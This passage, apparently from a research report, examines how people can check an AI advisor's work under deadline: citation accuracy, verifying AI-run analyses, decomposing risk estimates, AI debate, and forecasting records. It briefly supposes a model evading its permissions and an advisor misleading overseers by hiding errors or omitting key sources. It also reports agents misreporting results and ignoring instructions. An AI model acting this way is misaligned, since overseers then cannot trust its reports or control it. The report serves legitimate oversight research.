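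Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent or less for the others. In one answer, about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its claims to a Radio France segment but linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. It also treated the segment, which was satire, as news and added words to a direct quotation. Someone who opened the link would have seen at once that it was the wrong source, but to notice the satire they would have had to find the Radio France segment and understand the joke.

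Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU concludes that assistants struggle most with fast-moving stories. Urgent decisions are usually more like the earthquake question, because the facts are still changing while people try to summarize them.

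The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with significant problems fell from 51 percent in that test to 37 percent in the later one, so the assistants were improving. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Later tests by other organizations use different questions and methods, so they can't show whether the improvement continued.

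Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is more favorable to AI. The British fact-checking organization asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test. But a quick check would miss some of their errors. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to August 1, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Both figures were real and the subtraction was correct, but the answer wrongly included people who arrived on August 1.

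Gemini and Claude also sometimes gave an asylum allowance of £8.86 a week, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025. An old government page would support the outdated figure, so to catch the error, a checker has to find out whether the page is current. That may not be clear from the page.

### Is anything important missing?

A summary may leave out a report that would have changed the decision, even if every citation in it passes these checks. An AI advisor could also choose accurate sources that all support the same conclusion.

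The best evidence for trusting AI to find everything relevant comes from systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the research on a question under rules set in advance. The system otto-SR automates such reviews with OpenAI models from early 2025, and its developers compared it with human reviewers in a 2025 preprint. When selecting studies, otto-SR kept 96.7 percent of those that belonged in the review, while pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7 percent. Both correctly rejected about 98 percent of the studies that didn't belong. When copying data from the studies, otto-SR was right 93.1 percent of the time and the humans 79.7 percent.

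The developers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for careful medical reviews. This took two days, and they estimate it would have taken people about 12 work-years. The system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. In three reviews, the new analysis changed whether a result was statistically significant.

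If these results hold up, they weaken the case for having people recheck everything an AI finds. A human search that misses 18 percent of the relevant studies is a poor standard to check against. A team that replaced otto-SR's selection of studies with its own would probably make the review worse and take far longer.

These results may not apply directly to an emergency, though. The system's own developers reported them, and the comparison depends on who decides which studies belonged. More importantly, the Cochrane authors had already settled the question and the rules for including a study. In the running example, nobody has written down what makes an incident report relevant, and some of the evidence may be in a chat thread or an unlabelled folder. An AI that applies rules very well to a database of medical papers may be much less reliable when it has to decide where to look.

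Other researchers have studied single steps of the process. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) examined the copying of data from studies. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* explores whether agreement among several models can be used to screen studies.

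The staff can use part of this method in ten hours. They can write down which folders the AI advisor must search and what counts as relevant, so that they can check for omissions within a known set of files. They can also list a few relevant reports they already know of, without telling the AI, and see whether it finds them. If it misses one, they learn within a couple of minutes that its search is incomplete. They learn less if it finds them all, because an AI that misses one relevant report in five would still find three out of three known reports about half the time.

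### Tools that shorten the check

A short program can test whether sources exist. Rao and colleagues released one called urlhealth, which opens each link and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine. When AI models used it to correct their own citations, the share of broken links fell from 16 percent to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of links, often because a website blocked automated visits, but most of the unclassified links in a sample were fine.

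The model also has to use the tool properly. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds of correction. Staff would do better to run such a program themselves after the AI advisor has finished, so they don't depend on the AI to act on the result.

Matching quotations is a more powerful method because it also helps people check whether a source supports a claim. For every claim, the AI advisor has to give a passage copied word for word from the source. A program then searches the source for the passage and rejects the claim if the passage isn't there. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies this method to medical answers, using an automatic test to check that each quotation is verbatim and a separate AI judge to assess whether it fully supports the claim. An invented quotation will almost never pass the exact-match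 test, as long as people, rather than the AI, supply the copy of the source. The AI judge can make mistakes, so a person should still compare the quotation with the claim whenever the claim matters.

A related approach links each phrase in a summary to the one or two source sentences that support it, so a reader can click on a number and see where it appears in the source. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin and colleagues had a model select short source passages and then write its text from them. They reported that human checkers needed significantly less time to verify the text. This is encouraging, but the experiment used older models, and checkers with a deadline and a real decision to make may behave differently.

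In the running example, if quotations cut the time to check each citation for support from two minutes to 30 seconds, the staff would get through 60 citations in half an hour rather than two hours. They could use the other 90 minutes to check nine more citations for fairness.

Neither tool does much to prevent unfair quotation or omissions. If a report contains the sentence "We found no sign of a breach before March 3," the AI can accurately quote "We found no sign of a breach." The program will find those words and pass the claim. A highlighted passage may also discourage people from reading the text around it, so the link should open the full document at that point rather than show the passage alone.

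### Do people open the citations?

A citation that is quick to check protects people only if they check it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may exaggerate how often they do this, so the real figure could be lower.

Citations seem to reassure people even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. Participants trusted answers more when citations were present, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. Participants chose whether to check, so those who did may already have been suspicious.

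Strong-looking citations may even be a sign of errors. In a May 2026 study, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. The most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. This finding needs confirmation because Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model and has a business interest in chatbots needing outside evaluation. It is plausible, though, since a longer and more detailed answer has more places where an error could go unnoticed.

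Most of these people were reading casually, and a security team that knows it has to check will open more links. The danger is that it opens a few, finds nothing wrong and feels reassured about the rest. How much those checks should reassure the team depends on which links it opened.

### Which citations should people check first?

Suppose the AI advisor delivers a report with 200 citations, about as many as in GPT-5's deep research reports, and the staff have time to check 20. If they pick those 20 at random and 10 of the 200 are wrong, they have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one error. The first wrong citation has a 180 in 200 chance of going unchecked. If it does, the second has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on down to 171 in 191 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a 34 percent chance that the staff miss all 10.

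A random check is therefore fairly good at revealing a report that is bad throughout, but less good at showing that a report is sound. If 26 of the 200 citations were wrong, the staff would still find no errors in their sample about one time in 20.

A random check does much worse when a single error matters. If only one citation is wrong and the decision turns on it, staff who check 20 of the 200 citations have a 10 percent chance of picking it. To raise that to 90 percent, they would have to check 180 citations, which takes six hours at two minutes each. If the error is the date on which the model's permissions changed, the company could suspend a harmless model because of it, even though one error in 200 would be an excellent result in an ordinary audit.

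The staff should therefore start with the citations the decision depends on. They can find these by asking, for each claim in the report, whether they would choose differently if it were false. They should make this list themselves, because an AI advisor that misread a source may not recognize that it matters, and one trying to mislead them would have reason to leave it off. If the list has 10 citations, checking each for support and fairness takes two hours at 12 minutes apiece. The staff are then certain to check the one wrong citation, as long as they recognized that the decision depended on it.

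The staff can spend any remaining time checking a random sample of the other citations, which may show that the whole report is unreliable. If 3 of 20 random citations are wrong, probably around 30 of the full 200 are too, and the staff should stop relying on any claim they haven't checked.

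## Can people quickly check an analysis that an AI has run?

The staff in the running example also need numbers that no document contains. For instance, they want to know whether this morning's signs are isolated, so they ask the AI advisor to count the sessions over the last 30 days in which the model acted outside its permissions. The advisor can write and run the program in minutes. The staff have about two person-hours to check this count and every other analysis the advisor runs for them.

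People turn the query into a specified analysis by naming the access log and the dates, listing what to exclude (such as the company's own test accounts), saying how to count, and asking for a table with one row per day. The AI still writes the code and decides how to handle anything the instructions don't mention, such as an entry with no session number.

Some of those decisions are repairs that nobody notices. Suppose 2 percent of the log's lines are damaged, and the program skips them to finish. The table will look complete, but if the damage happened during the breach, the program has skipped the lines that matter most. The staff should ask for a list of every entry that the program skipped or changed.

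### What counts as a session?

Suppose one customer's log shows six requests by the model, all for closed records. They came at 9:00, 9:10, 9:50, 11:30 and 23:50, and at 0:05 the next day. The number of sessions depends on what counts as the end of a session.

| Definition of a session | Sessions |
|---|---|
| It ends after 30 minutes without a request | 4 |
| It ends after 60 minutes without a request | 3 |
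| It is one calendar day | 2 |
| It runs from login to logout, and the customer stayed logged in | 1 |

All four counts are correct, although a reader could take four sessions for a pattern and one for an accident. The phrase "acted outside its permissions" is just as ambiguous. The staff have to specify whether it includes requests that the system blocked, and whether to apply today's permissions or the ones in force at the time.

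Trained researchers also get different numbers from the same written description. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce the results of a published study on immigration and support for social policy. They gave 39 teams the original code and 46 teams only a description of the method. Of the teams with the code, 24 came within 1 percent of the original number for at least 95 percent of the results, compared with three of the teams with only the description.

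For example, the teams had treated missing values differently or disagreed about whether someone who helps in a family business is employed. Two common statistics programs round a final 5 differently. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) also attributes failed reproductions to such unstated choices. But the teams with only a description matched the original's direction and statistical significance for 89 percent of results. A loose specification may therefore be enough to show whether violations are rising, but not whether they passed a threshold of ten.

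The staff can ask for the count under all four definitions, which usually means changing a line or two of code. If all four counts would lead to the same choice, they don't need to settle the definition. In case the counts would lead to different choices, they should pick a definition before they see the results, so that nobody picks the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

They should also write the definition where all five can see it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach, 2026) describes teams on a deadline whose members worked in private AI sessions, which made it harder for them to understand one another's work. Two staff members could easily bring incompatible counts to the same meeting.

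### Five quick checks

The times below are illustrative, for one query that flags 60 sessions out of 5,000.

| Check | Time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on a fresh copy of the log | 5 minutes | Invented or miscopied numbers | Any error in the code |
| Run it on a small log with a known answer | 20 minutes | Wrong handling of the cases in the small log | Cases that nobody thought to include |
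| Have a second AI system write its own code | 15 minutes | Slips in one program, and gaps in the instructions | A wrong definition that both systems follow |
| Reconcile the totals | 5 minutes | Dropped or double-counted entries | Entries in the wrong category |
| Read the raw records behind the result | 30 minutes | Sessions that the program should not have counted | Most of the sessions that it failed to count |

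For the second check, a staff member can write a 20-line log by hand and count its sessions. The log should include awkward cases, such as a session that runs past midnight and a duplicate entry. The AI advisor shouldn't see the log before writing the code, because it could write code that works only for those 20 lines.

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to open-source software. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they turn down good human work. (They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted.)

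Many of their objections were to untidy code, which takes longer to read but matters less for a query that the staff will use once. Other changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the AI had no chance to revise its work after feedback. Current systems may therefore do better, but a test still checks only for the problems its writer thought of.

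A second AI system is most useful when its result differs from the first system's. If one counts 60 sessions and the other 74, the instructions were probably unclear. The staff should ask both systems to list the sessions as well as count them, so that they can start by checking the sessions that appear on only one list.

Checking that the totals match takes only simple arithmetic. The flagged and unflagged sessions should add up to 5,000, and the number of lines the program read should equal the number in the log. If it read only 98 percent of them, someone has to find out what happened to the rest.

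A staff member can read the raw records of all 60 flagged sessions in 30 minutes, at 30 seconds each. Finding sessions that the program missed is much harder. If it missed 20, someone who reads 50 of the other 4,940 at random has only about an 18 percent chance of finding even one. A different search of the log works better, such as listing every closed record that the model opened and confirming that each one belongs to a flagged session.

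The five checks together take 75 minutes for this query, which leaves 45 minutes, enough to rerun and reconcile four simpler analyses at ten minutes each. The staff can't save time by asking the AI how sure it is. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that rerun published research code. The agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing would.

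### Finding errors is harder than reproducing results

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, compared researchers who had AI help with researchers who didn't, in an experiment with almost the same deadline. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code and propose further tests of its conclusions.

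About a third of the teams worked without AI, and another third used ChatGPT as they liked. The rest had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper, the data or the code themselves. An error counted as major if it could in principle affect the paper's claims.

| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
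| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams, but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in minor errors could easily be chance. A team can tell when it has reproduced a result, because its number matches the paper's. To find a major error, it has to understand what the researchers meant to calculate and notice that the code does something else. People who let an AI read the code for them may understand it less well, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. In the running example, whoever checks the session count should read the query themselves before asking an AI what it does.

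The experiment took place in 2024, and its 37 percent figure is badly out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work alone on 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93 percent of the tasks right and Codex got 62 percent. In a small randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people working with an agent reproduced results in less than half the time taken by people working alone. But both studies are mainly about rerunning code, so they don't show whether newer systems would help people find major errors.

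Alizadeh and colleagues also found that telling an AI what result to expect can make it less accurate. In ten of their tasks, some of the data or code was missing, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Claude Code gave that answer every time when it had only the data and code. When it also had the published paper, it was right only 63 percent of the time, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but staff can easily keep their own guesses out of the request.

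People are biased in a similar way. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* warns that researchers check surprising results thoroughly, while errors in expected results can go unnoticed. If the staff hope for a harmless explanation, they may check a count of 60 carefully but accept a count of zero without checking. A program that failed to read the log could also report zero.

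### Good engineering, bad research

AI agents can do every technical step of an analysis and still not answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model credit. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. But researchers who had written the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

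The agent tried six signals for detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. It found that none worked well enough and argued that no useful signal of this kind existed. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". Six failures don't show that a seventh signal would fail, but staff who reran the agent's experiments could have confirmed every number without noticing this problem.

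An AI reviewer had made the same criticism, but the agents gave the most serious criticisms about as much weight as minor ones and mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored some explicit instructions, such as a page limit, so people should check that an AI followed their specification, especially on a long job.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case because it was instructed to double-check. The remaining errors were errors of judgment, and limiting AI to checkable tasks leaves judgment to people.

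The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers who ran the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. When one of the two tests was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, similar problems appeared, but newer models might do better.

### A certified result that took a month to check

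Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to check AI work, because a computer can certify many steps in a proof. AdaBoost is a machine learning method that combines many weak prediction rules into a stronger one. It repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that the latest rule got wrong. In 2012, researchers formally asked whether those weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) presents a counterexample that GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped construct.

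Producing the construction took about two weeks and more than 100 queries, and verifying it took over a month. GPT-5.4 Pro ran for about 19 hours on exploration and failed attempts, 33 hours on building and refining the counterexample, and only 12.5 hours on verification. People therefore did most of the verification work. Wang says the review was slow mainly because the AI's explanations had gaps and ambiguities.

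A program certified 16 statements in the proof with exact arithmetic, and a second program confirmed the main inequalities. But both programs followed the same mathematical specification, so a mistake in it would have affected both. People also had to check that the certified statements were the ones the proof needed and read the rest of the argument. If two AI systems agreed on a session count, the staff would have a similar but smaller task, because they would still have to decide whether it was the count they needed.

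Wang judges that checking the result was still far less work than finding it without AI would have been. The figures of two weeks and a month come from a single project and measure calendar time, not hours worked. But even if the work took only a fraction of that time, a team with ten hours couldn't have used the result.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra later helped simplify the counterexample, cutting its training examples from 10<sup>30</sup> to 2,500 and halving the number of regions to check. So an AI can also make its own work easier to check. The staff could ask for a shorter query, or for code that prints the log lines behind each flagged session.

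### Which analyses can people check by the deadline?

People can usually check counts, sorted lists, timelines and before-and-after comparisons, because they can define them in a few sentences, work out a small case by hand and open the records behind the result. They can't check a forecast of whether the model will misbehave tomorrow, even if they can rerun the code that produced it.

Analyses with many steps are also risky. If an analysis has ten steps and each is independently right 98 percent of the time, the whole analysis is right only about 82 percent of the time. The staff should ask for the result of each step, or use a simpler analysis that answers nearly the same question.

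Even a simple, correct count may not help them choose, because they need to know whether the breach is real or only a mislabelled permission. One wrong label could make hundreds of harmless requests look like violations, so a high count fits both explanations. A low count doesn't rule out a real breach, since the model could have copied thousands of records in a single session.

Before running a query, the staff should decide what result they would expect under each explanation. If the cause is a wrong label, nearly all the violations should involve that label and begin on the day someone changed it. If the model is looking for ways around its permissions, the violations are more likely to involve several labels and to have started without any such change. A table of violations by label and date helps the staff tell the two explanations apart and is about as easy to check as the session count.

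## Can a risk assessment be broken into parts that people can check?

Even if the staff can tell a wrong label from deliberate behavior, they still have to judge how dangerous the model is, and they can't quickly check an AI advisor's answer. They could try splitting the answer into smaller estimates, having two AI systems debate it, or relying on the advisor's record on similar questions.

### Multiplying three estimates

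Suppose the AI advisor splits the risk of leaving the model running into three factors. It estimates a 0.5 chance that the model was deliberately looking for ways around its permissions, a 0.4 chance that, if so, it would do this again before a fix, and a 0.1 chance that the repeat would cause serious harm. Multiplying the three gives 0.02, or 2 percent.

The staff might just as easily have accepted 0.75, 0.6 and 0.15. Each of these is only 50 percent higher than the original estimate, but their product is 6.75 percent, more than three times the original total. If the staff would suspend the model at a risk of 5 percent, they should leave it running under the original estimates but suspend it under these. So the total can be badly wrong even if each factor looks reasonable.

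Errors in the factors partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose each of three factors is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. All three err in the same direction only one time in four, and the rest of the time the product is off by a factor of 1.5. But if the advisor tends to play down danger, all three may be too low, which makes the product about 3.4 times too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying estimates is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

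The split can also leave out a way for harm to happen, and staff may not notice the omission by checking the factors that are listed. These three factors cover only deliberate behavior. If the cause is a wrong label, the model will probably keep opening closed records until someone corrects the label. Suppose the chance of a wrong label is 0.5, the chance of a repeat is then 0.8, and the chance of serious harm is 0.05. This adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05, or another 2 percent, which doubles the total risk.

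Another common mistake is forgetting that the later factors depend on the earlier ones. A model that has deliberately evaded its permissions twice may be pursuing something valuable, so someone who estimates the harm from an average unauthorized request will choose too low a number. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review of forecasting research, cites several critics who argue that multiplying probabilities reliably underestimates risk. The review found little evidence that decomposition improves forecasts.

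### When splitting an estimate helps

The evidence is better for estimates of quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, direct estimates were off by a factor of about 93 on average, compared with 1.9 for estimates built from parts. Splitting the estimate into parts helped with five of the six very large numbers.

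Splitting a question into parts usually made estimates of the smaller numbers worse. Direct estimates of how many Argentines immigrate to the United States each year were off by a factor of about 5, and estimates built from parts were off by a factor of about 47. People were as unsure about each part as they were about the total, so splitting the question gave them more chances to go wrong. In 1975, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, had found that splitting is especially valuable when people know little about the answer.

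Splitting the assessment might help because the staff know little about the chance of serious harm, but only if they know more about the parts. They may have no better idea whether the model acted deliberately than whether it is dangerous. The experiments also used quantities listed in almanacs, so they don't show how well people estimate the probability of a one-off event.

Splitting a risk assessment is most useful when it turns part of the judgment into a specified analysis. For example, the advisor can count how many of the closed records contain payment details, which helps the staff judge how harmful a repeat would be. The staff can check that count, but they still have to decide how to convert it into a probability.

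They can also multiply together the lowest values they would accept for each factor, then do the same with the highest. As with the session count, the exact numbers matter only if the two results would lead to different choices. In the example, cutting each original factor by a third gives a risk of about 0.6 percent, and raising each by half gives 6.75 percent, so a team with a 5 percent threshold would still have to decide which numbers to believe.

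### Judges who each see one step

A more ambitious idea is to break up the reasoning as well as the numbers. The factored cognition hypothesis, which *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) attributes to Stuhlmüller, is that people can divide tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. If this is true of risk assessments, different people could check different steps of an AI's argument even if nobody had time to check all of it.

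The research organization Ought (2020) tested this with Roger Ebert's movie reviews. An expert read a review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

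Judges did no better than chance when they had no argument to read. With the arguments, the method classified 69 percent of 49 claims correctly. It approved only 1 of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Even this result is optimistic, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Accuracy was 55 percent under another setting they reported.

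The researchers examined a setting under which nine false claims passed. In eight of those cases, judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. Judges also lacked context. One false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, was supported with quotations that described them as "kids" and "brats." The judges couldn't see the part of the review that mentioned one of them had graduated from college.

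In the more recent *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks. People answered the subtasks that the model was unsure about, and the model combined all the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search.

The method failed completely on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. Each set contributed only about ten questions, and GPT-5-mini is far from the best current model. But the staff could easily make the same mistake. They could correctly answer a dozen small questions about which records the model opened and when, and still not know whether it meant to get around its permissions.

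### Checking only the step in dispute

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person judges which answer is right. AI safety researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do.

Suppose one AI gives a 64-step argument that the model is safe to leave running. At five minutes per step, a judge would need more than five hours to check it all. But if the other AI knows which step is wrong, it can point to it, and the judge can check that step in five minutes. If the other AI has a strong incentive to find a mistake but can't, this is some evidence that the argument is sound. The method therefore depends on whether the other AI can find a flaw and whether the judge can recognize it.

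Debate fits confinement well when it leads to a fact that people can look up. One AI might argue that a single wrong label explains all the violations, and the other might reply with three violations that involved a different label. The staff then need to open only three log entries to see which AI is right. But if the two AIs disagree about whether the chance of serious harm is 0.1 or 0.15, the staff can't settle the disagreement by checking the log.

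In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a more serious problem that they found by running debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains an error nobody can locate. They illustrate this with a dispute over whether a huge number is prime. The honest debater can prove that the number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding the factors, which is practically impossible.

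Barnes and Christiano don't think this simple example would fool a real judge, but they found they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge sees a complicated argument that one side insists is sound and the other insists has an error somewhere. If one of 64 steps is wrong and the judge checks one at random, the chance of finding the error is less than 2 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, mention newer debate rules meant to reduce this risk, but that work is theoretical.

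A debater can also mislead the judge using only correct claims. Barnes and Christiano would let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. This is reasonable, but in a risk assessment the judge may still have to weigh all the evidence, which the debate was supposed to avoid.

They conclude that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to verify in this way. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check. The same may be true of a capable AI advisor. If so, people who insist on checkable reasons will sometimes reject a correct judgment.

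### How well do people judge debates?

Three experiments compared debate with hearing from a single advisor. In each, a person chose between two answers, one of which was right.

| Subject | Debaters | Correct before | Correct after debate | Correct after one advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that the judge couldn't read (2023) | People | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
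| Little-known scientific and technological developments (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% for debate, 51% for one advisor | 58% | 49% |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the oldest result. The debaters could quote short passages from the story, and the software marked each quotation as genuine, so the judge always had some evidence that neither side could fake. But when GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than a single advisor. The paper suggests that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to show.

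*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit from debates between AI systems. But when a single persuasive advisor argued for the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it only 49 percent of the time.

Debate's lead over a single advisor probably overstates how much debate would help in practice, because the researchers randomly assigned the answer the advisor argued for, and a real advisor would usually be right more than half the time. The improvement over what people believed beforehand is a fairer measure, and it is smaller in the COVID-19 experiment, at about 7 percentage points.

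In the newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points to 58 percent, which is still poor for a choice between two answers. The task was hard, though, because the participants weren't experts and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident.

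AI models did much better on the same questions without any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85 percent of the time before it read the debates and 79 percent afterward, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Both models are well behind the current ones. These results are evidence against leaving the judgment to people, at least when those people know little about the subject. A security team judging its own company's logs should do better than strangers recruited online, but these experiments don't show how much better.

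Debates don't take long. Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of 100 words, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment a task took about 11 minutes. At that rate, if all five staff members judged a debate on each of the three risk factors, they would spend about 2.75 person-hours, compared with 20 person-hours for assessing the overall risk together. But a dispute over thousands of log entries would probably take longer to follow than one about face masks.

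The staff should each write down a verdict before talking. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65 percent of the time. Letting people discuss the debate for three to ten minutes didn't make them more accurate.

People checking a risk assessment might not need a full debate. Elasky and colleagues studied AI judges on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better when an AI critic challenged the proposed answer, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

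In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. The study used no human judges and only problems with definite answers. Still, the staff could easily ask a second AI system for one critique and test its claims, though they shouldn't count the critique itself as a check.

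### How good are AI forecasters?

People who can't check a risk judgment may still want to know how often the advisor's past judgments were right. The largest public records of past judgments are for forecasts of events. Researchers usually grade these with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

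ForecastBench is a regularly updated test that compares AI models with people, including superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. Lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives scores of 0.122 to 0.136 for leading models from 2024, about 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters. Those models forecast about as well as ordinary people and clearly worse than the best forecasters.

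The gap has since narrowed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a system that searches for information before it forecasts achieved results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The developers were evaluating their own system, and the paper describes ForecastBench as relatively easy.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) still describes experts as ahead of frontier models on ForecastBench, but the comparisons it cites are from 2025 and don't cover the models released this year. A frontier model alone may also do worse than a system built around one, which could explain why the two accounts differ. The best AI forecasters may match experts on some public questions, but it is too early to say they do in general.

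*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) argues that how well language models forecast depends heavily on the type of question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a test on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Frontier models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than someone who just gave the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. Overconfidence would be dangerous in a risk advisor, because it might put a risk at 2 percent when the real figure is several times higher.

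### Three hundred cases without a mistake

Before staff could trust an advisor's judgment without checking it, they would need a record long enough to show that its error rate is low. Suppose the advisor gives yes-or-no advice, such as whether a breach is real, and people later learn the answer. If the cases are independent, staff can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below *q* after the advisor gets about 3/*q* cases in a row right. This is because an advisor with error rate *q* has a (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting *n* cases in a row right, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*q*.

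| Error rate to rule out | Correct cases needed in a row | Time at ten comparable emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | 3 years |
| 5% | About 60 | 6 years |
| 1% | About 300 | 30 years |

A single mistake makes the wait longer. With one error on the record, the company would need about 475 cases to claim an error rate below 1 percent, which would take more than 47 years. AI companies replace their models within months, so the advisor would be replaced long before then, and people can't assume that a new model has the same error rate as the old one.

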